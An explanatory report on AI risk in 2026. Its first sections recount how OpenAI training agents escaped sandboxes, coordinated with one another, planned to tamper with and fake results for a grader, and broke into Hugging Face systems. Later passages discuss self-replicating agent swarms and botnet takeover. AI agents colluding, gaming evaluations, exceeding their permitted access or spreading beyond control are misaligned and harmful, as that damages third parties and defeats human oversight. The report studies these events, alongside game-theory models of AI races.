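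The trouble began during training in May, when OpenAI was running its agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file left a note on that service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

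OpenAI missed several chances to understand what was happening. In late May, a team noticed some of the messages, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were communicating through the package service, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service. Security staff took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The leaders of the response did not realise how important the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

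That test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. About 50 agents joined within hours. Over the following days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public.

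The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to deceive or tamper with it. One agent with a large computing allowance took over much of the coordination and assigned work to hundreds of others. Recruiter agents persuaded those near the end of their allowance to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest useful information.

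The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues consider this a more important motive than stealing answers, which had been the usual explanation. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used two unknown flaws to read files on the company's servers and then run commands on them. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack.

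OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and gained administrator control over one group of machines. They used a hijacked customer application at another company, Modal, as a base. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack slowed. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI detected them on 19 July, 11 days after the new message board appeared.

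The agents did not need to do any of this, even to achieve their own goal. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed with the flags they had calculated at the start.

Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. At least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked actions, apparently small tests of a way to fool the automated grader. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about this tampering concerned the grader and never mentioned deceiving people. The same method could still make it harder for people to reconstruct what an agent had done.

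### Negligence or misalignment

OpenAI blames both the models' training and its own precautions. During training, agents had earned rewards for cheating in complicated ways, which may have made the behaviour more likely. Other training had taught agents to work together, and some did so even when they were supposed to work alone. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and too readily accepted goals from other agents.

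The safeguards missing from the test would probably have helped. In later tests, the instructions and software from OpenAI's public service cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company made these judgements after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the same measures would have worked in July.

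Some experts think the word "rogue" gives the models too much credit. Misra told ETV Bharat that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside a sandbox with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, called the incident negligence. They have a good case about how the agents got out, since OpenAI had disabled protections and misread warnings. But lax security does not explain why most of the agents on the message board joined the attack, although their reasoning often identified it as outside their task. An agent can also cause damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it, without any desire for freedom or power.

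Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' systems. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents vary greatly in seriousness, so the total is a better measure of how widespread the problem is than of how dangerous it is. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

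The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. The three investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

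### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei (2026) thinks a more capable group of agents could do far more damage. In September 2026, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to seize the whole internet using a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and gave this as a reason to slow AI development. He did not say how probable a takeover was.

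Amodei's argument assumes that agents' abilities will improve very quickly. If they doubled every eight months, as Britain's AI Security Institute found for some cyber abilities, they would grow about 1.7-fold in six months and 2.8-fold in a year. The step from breaking into one company to controlling the internet looks much larger than that. Amodei expects progress to be faster than in the past because AI is increasingly used to build its successors.

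He also assumes that the future swarm will be about as misaligned as the one in July. OpenAI has since changed its training and monitoring, which may make a repeat less likely there. A hostile state would not need misaligned agents, because it could remove a model's safeguards and order a swarm to attack.

The hardest part of the scenario is keeping the agents running. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended. An independent swarm would need computers of its own. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin (2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*) that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, while a swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a company can cut off access to a commercial model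 and someone has to pay for the computers that run an open one.

In October, Anthropic published experiments on how agents might escape that constraint. A malicious agent combined the computing power of cheap internet-connected devices to run other models, and models copied themselves across a simplified test network. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (weights) could do many of the necessary tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models did complete it after the researchers removed some security measures. Anthropic said small models could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

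A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A cheap television box has far less memory than that, so the agent had to split the work among several devices. The devices then spend much of their time passing data to each other, and parts of the copying process could take days.

Even a slow program can spread widely if each copy produces more than one new copy before someone removes it. Suppose each copy takes three days to spread and infects two more groups of devices. Starting from one group, the twentieth generation would contain about a million groups after 60 days. If defenders remove copies fast enough that each infects only 0.9 others on average, a thousand infected groups shrink to about 350 after ten generations. Defenders therefore don't have to stop every copy, as long as they keep that average below one everywhere for long enough.

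The AI research group Palisade tested whether models could copy themselves from one computer to another, and some did. But the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test networks to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and doubted that the models would do as well in a company with even moderate monitoring. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October post, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a program that runs across many devices may have no single place from which to shut it down.

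More powerful computers would remove much of the difficulty. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests that an agent could rent them from a cloud company and stop depending on its developer. Anthropic's experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres, whose owners might also notice unpaid bills or strange activity. Kevin Hamlen, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, told CBS News that criminals would pose this danger only once they had enough dedicated computing power for long enough. A state such as China already has that. The shortage of computing power is therefore a better argument against an accidental takeover than against a deliberate attack.

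Past botnets give some idea of how much larger an attack would have to be to cause damage on the scale of a civilisation. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices between them. The internet connects billions of devices, so even three million is at most about one in a thousand.

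Attackers can do great harm without controlling most devices. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a worldwide effect. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build a program that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link. The variety of routers and operating systems would offer limited protection against a program that spreads through one popular app.

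Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asks what "take over" would mean in practice. The evidence gives little reason to expect control of nearly every network at once by September 2027. Amodei's worry is much easier to defend if the phrase means a persistent botnet that disrupts important services and costs billions to remove. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers the scenario worth studying but says nobody knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

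### Warnings from inside Anthropic

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a much broader warning. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the posts quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many senior staff express more fear in private than to journalists.

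The warning reached a huge audience. Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were among those who responded, and Fortune (2026) took the response as a sign that politicians could now discuss human extinction from AI without seeming eccentric. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*.

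These are informed opinions, and nobody has measured the probability they describe. Coxon can credibly report what colleagues say in private, which is useful evidence of how worried they are. But insiders can be wrong, and people who talk mainly to each other may come to share mistakes. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a rate calculated from past events. Neither warning has much to do with hostile states, since both mainly concern superintelligence that its own developers fail to control.

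### Why states hold back, and when they might not

A government has strong selfish reasons not to start a pandemic or bring down the world's networks. A contagious disease would spread to the government's own population, and vaccinating everyone in advance would be difficult to hide. China's economy depends on foreign customers, shipping and payments. Russia and Iran need buyers for their oil, and North Korea's hackers need working cryptocurrency markets to steal from. A government that caused millions of deaths would also have to expect retaliation, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

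Such reasons do not always stop a government from preparing. The Soviet Union built a large biological weapons programme despite the danger to its own people. Leaders may want a weapon as a threat or a last resort, or because they suspect that an enemy has one. Any such programme can have an accident. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten programmes each have a one-in-200 chance of a serious pathogen escape in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%, even if no government orders an attack. Most escapes would not cause a pandemic, but fear of retaliation would do little to make them less likely.

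Deterrence also weakens when the harm from an attack would stay contained. A toxin does not spread from person to person, and an attack on one country's power grid need not damage the attacker's. Governments may therefore be more willing to use such weapons than a contagious disease, especially during a war. They may also misjudge how far the harm will spread. A self-spreading program aimed at one country could reach others that use the same software, including the country that released it.

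A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker, which is harder now that small groups can mount sophisticated attacks. A government might expect to escape blame, or a victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Leaders who expect to lose power or their lives anyway have less to fear from retaliation. If agents attack without orders from any government, there is nobody to deter, although a frightened victim might not believe that no government gave the order.

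Terrorist groups are even harder to deter because they may have no territory to defend, and some of their members are willing to die. In October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the attack may happen. The predictions are also opinion, but they are framed so that events could prove them wrong. Preventing such an attack depends mainly on keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would use them, and a state that steals or copies a model may not guard it as carefully as its developer did.

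## Why competing developers take more risk than they would choose together

If Anthropic is right that a developer that stops alone lets the least careful companies set the pace, every developer could prefer a slower, safer race and still take part in a fast one. Economists and philosophers have modeled this problem mathematically to identify conditions under which caution is a losing strategy. Most of the numbers in their models are invented, so the models can't predict what OpenAI or China will do.

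### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the care the team took. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

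A team values a safe win of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Taking slightly less care makes a team slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it the greater its enmity towards the others. It also adds some risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when each team sets its care at μ/(en), where e is enmity and μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for two teams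 to zero. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage.

The race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Teams have a reason to take more risk when they learn that they are weak, or that they lead but a rival is close behind.

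Armstrong and colleagues found some exceptions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. More teams can also mean less risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

### A two-developer example

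A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why enmity matters so much. Two equally capable developers each choose to be careful or hasty. If only one is hasty, it always wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, and a hasty winner causes one with probability d.

If both developers are careful, each can expect a payoff of 1 − e/2. A developer that hurries while its rival is careful can expect 1 − d, so it does better by hurrying whenever d is below e/2. If its rival hurries, a developer can expect (1 − d)(1 − e) by being careful and (1 − d)(1 − e/2) by hurrying, so hurrying is better if there is any enmity.

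| Payoff to a developer when d = 0.1 | High enmity (e = 0.8) | Low enmity (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| It hurries and its rival is careful | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It is careful and its rival hurries | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Both hurry | 0.54 | 0.855 |

When enmity is high, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 0.54 when they could have had 0.60 by being careful. Promises don't help, because each developer would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. A penalty for hurrying would remove a developer's reason to hurry against a careful rival if it were above 0.30, and would make the developer careful whatever its rival did if it were above 0.36. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

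When enmity between two developers is low, they are in a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each developer prefers to be careful if the other is, and hurries only for fear that the other will. Caution is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than about 47% likely to be careful. Assurance that the other is being careful is therefore enough to keep both careful, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting access to a company) could provide some of it.

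Governments that see each other as enemies therefore need penalties as well as good evidence of what the others are doing, while companies that could live with each other's success may need only the evidence. But a company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity (e), even if it admires the rival.

High enmity also makes very large risks look acceptable. At an enmity of 0.8, a developer facing a careful rival does better by hurrying until the chance of disaster reaches 40%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

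### When disaster is worse than defeat

A disaster could be far worse than losing to even the most hated rival. Suppose the developers in the high-enmity example value a disaster at −4 instead of 0. Hurrying against a careful rival is then worth 0.50, less than the 0.60 from mutual caution, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But if the rival hurries, a developer still does better by hurrying too (0.14) than by being careful (−0.22). The hasty rival would endanger them both anyway, so a careful developer would only lose the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which a catastrophe that would hit every player cancels out of the decision and leaves the fear that someone else will act first.

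Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They model two states, one ahead of the other, that must each race or pause without knowing who would win. If the states don't expect losing control of AI to harm them much, both race. As the expected harm rises, the game can become a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Eventually, the expected harm is high enough that each pauses whatever the other does. But in some cases the state that is ahead pauses while the one behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

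The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. They acknowledge that states act on the danger they perceive, so a government that doubts the warnings will race even if they are right.

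An experiment with human players supports the worry that developers who fall behind will take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same kind of game, describes the rules. Unsafe development pays more in every round but raises a company's chance of losing all its winnings at the end, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. The players risked only their own winnings. Damage caused by a real developer would also fall on other people, so the developer has less reason to be careful than the players did.

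### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race as a commercial one. Three developers pass through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each gains market share by arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. To accept another month of delay, a racing developer requires 33 times the reduction in danger that the three would require if they decided together.

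The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if developers did not compete for market share, and 33% if they still competed but each took into account all the danger from its own research. The two incentives reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger has more to gain from anything that rewards speed.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers in the model would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this hard, and its comparisons are more useful than its absolute figures. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53% with two developers instead of three, and rises to 81% with four. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance only to about 54%, partly because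 they would respond by racing faster. One developer slowing down alone would achieve much less than a rule that bound all three.

The model also implies an unexpected remedy. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But hostile states would receive the findings too, which Gan leaves out. Fear of those states therefore rules out one of the few ways to slow a race without policing the developers.

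### Repeated races

Developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading model is ahead of that research, and it would end both companies' profits.

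If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and both can keep to the pace of safety research for purely selfish reasons. At levels of danger in between, either behavior can last, and the threat that its rival will start racing again deters a company from abandoning the pace of safety research.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Pacing can last only if the danger from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each company would get if both raced. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The companies count only their own lost profits,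 so they may keep racing even when the danger to everyone else is far too high.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company races undetected for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety research, which moves at half the company's top speed, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour disclosing companies' internal progress before release. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but they model a single race, in which teams can use what they learn only to decide how much care to give up. When the race is repeated, teams can also use it to catch a cheat.

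Even in the high-enmity example, repeated competition could give both developers reason to be careful. Suppose they compete again with each generation of models unless a disaster ends the competition, and that once one has hurried, the other is never careful again. Each then does better by being careful if the chance of another round is at least about 62%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve a country's own interest. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once, with less reason to cooperate. Recursive self-improvement could have that effect.

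### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can take too much risk even if none of them cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step without the others' consent. Each judges independently whether the step is good, and whoever is most optimistic takes it.

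If a model would be dangerous to release, and each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five developers with a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For ten it is 65%. The formula assumes independent mistakes. Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure back towards 10%. A developer that mistakenly releases open weights cannot recall them.

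The five developers could remove most of this risk by voting. If a release required at least three of them to judge it safe, the chance of a dangerous release would fall below 1%. American microbiologists made this kind of group decision in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines.

Developers who can't consult each other can still ask why nobody else has acted, and become warier of acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all decision-makers equally, because those who allow for their own fallibility will act less often. In a commercial race, though, a developer can't easily tell whether a rival is holding back out of caution or isn't ready.

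*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a rule against acting alone, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right when most of their peers disagreed. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In any case, the record of mavericks in general is weak evidence about releases that nobody can undo.

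The curse can also prevent an agreement to be careful. If a good agreement needs all five developers to accept it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it fails is again 41%.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to develop AI carefully if others do.

| Condition | What it means | What could help |
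|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Openness about what companies intend and do |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if everyone is careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if others hurry | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low advantage | A hasty company gains little if others are careful | Fines, lawsuits and lost customers |
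| Shared downside | All lose a lot if everyone hurries | Fines and lost customers |

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually keep cutting back on safety to beat each other to market. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI to have the same effect.

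Customers struggle to judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. Some customers, such as the hackers using Artex, prefer models with fewer safeguards.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a twentieth of the cost. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says he wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but also wants regulation because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Regulation is difficult too, because regulators need detailed technical knowledge and companies can move abroad.

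Askell and colleagues also warn that being first may matter less than developers think. Companies that come later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if they benefit enough from this, the incentive to race mostly disappears.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can reward care as well as haste. His "Race to the Top" works partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that is careful alone loses less than the race models assume, because it gains staff and its rivals start to copy it.

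Anthropic's history offers mixed evidence. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delay lost Anthropic business without preventing the race.

Safety policies give the theory better support. Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks with a similar structure. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large developers under similar regulatory pressure might have arrived at similar policies anyway, which makes the theory hard to test.

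Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. The second race doesn't make up for the first if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes they are. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, but it also has the most to lose if its rivals don't slow down.

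The recruiting argument is most convincing for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a safety policy. It is less convincing for slowing down, because rivals that don't slow down gain an advantage. Amodei treated the two differently in his September essay, committing Anthropic unilaterally to admitting embedded evaluators but saying that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry.

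## What a single developer can hold back

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind less careful rivals, yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both showed restraint without waiting for an agreement. They kept discoveries secret, limited who could use finished models, and stopped or postponed training. Both had promised years earlier to add safeguards once their models became dangerous enough, though they have since loosened those promises.

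### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private and proves who sent them. Researchers at both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

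The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They had expected the move to take several years.

Anthropic does publish findings that nobody can readily use for an attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explains how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

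Secrecy can only delay a hostile state, because if two companies found the weaknesses independently, others can too. The announcement also helps such a state a little, since it tells foreign mathematicians that there is something to find and that it isn't in the post-quantum standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile state has a 5% chance each month of finding a weakness by itself. After seven months, roughly the time the companies have given themselves, there is a 70% chance that it still hasn't found one. If the announcement makes it search harder and doubles the monthly chance to 10%, that falls to 48%. The risk of discovery accumulates each month, so the speed of the repairs matters as much as the secrecy.

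The companies had to say something, because few organisations replace working software without a reason. But with only a vague warning, a bank with thousands of systems can't tell which ones to replace first, and outside mathematicians can't check the claim.

AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have refused. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't account for the chance that adversaries will steal the findings. Reportedly, neither company's security is good enough to keep out a determined state, and a few pages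 of mathematics are far easier to steal than a model's weights.

### Physicists and nuclear fission

Physicists faced a similar choice in early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin had discovered that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on that question.

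Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem in New York, disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, pointing out that an American team had already published related results. In April 1939, his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Within days, German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives. The Americans saw no point in holding back alone and published their own measurements.

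Secrecy took hold only in 1940, after the war had begun. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite could work in a reactor, and a committee of American scientists began to screen papers on fission before journals printed them. German researchers tested less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but it is the clearest case of scientists withholding knowledge that an opponent could have used.

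Stopping publication also drew attention to the research. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that fission papers had almost disappeared and that the best-known American physicists in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so Flyorov's letter was only one reason for the Soviet programme.

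Joliot-Curie's refusal to withhold his results was enough to end the first attempt at secrecy, and today more laboratories could make the same choice. A leak could also do harm faster now. A country that knew a chain reaction was possible still needed years to build reactors and factories, while someone who learns how to break a cipher may need little more than computers.

### Restricting who can use a model

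A developer can keep a finished model off the market and still let chosen organisations use it. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but did not offer one to the general public until June, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's summary of a post by Dario Amodei.

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has a trained Mythos-class model |
| 7 April | It announces Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only |
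| 22 May | About 50 partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws with it |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public |
| 9 November | It releases Fable 5.2 generally and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations |

Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations whose software much of the world depends on. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux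 Foundation among the first partners. The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model*.

By 22 May, the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or more than 220 a day since the launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress on software security used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws, but is now limited by how fast they can check, report and repair them. A head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders finish repairs before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic has not shown how many of these flaws were still open when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June.

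The restriction reduced Anthropic's revenue and narrowed its lead. It also disadvantaged everyone outside the programme. A hospital or small software company without access had to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems, or hope that attackers wouldn't. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes admitting another 150 organisations, each of which had to meet the company's requirements. That helps, but access can leak from each new organisation. Contractors had already used Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks in April. This may be the incident described in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports that a group on the chat service Discord gained access on the first day.

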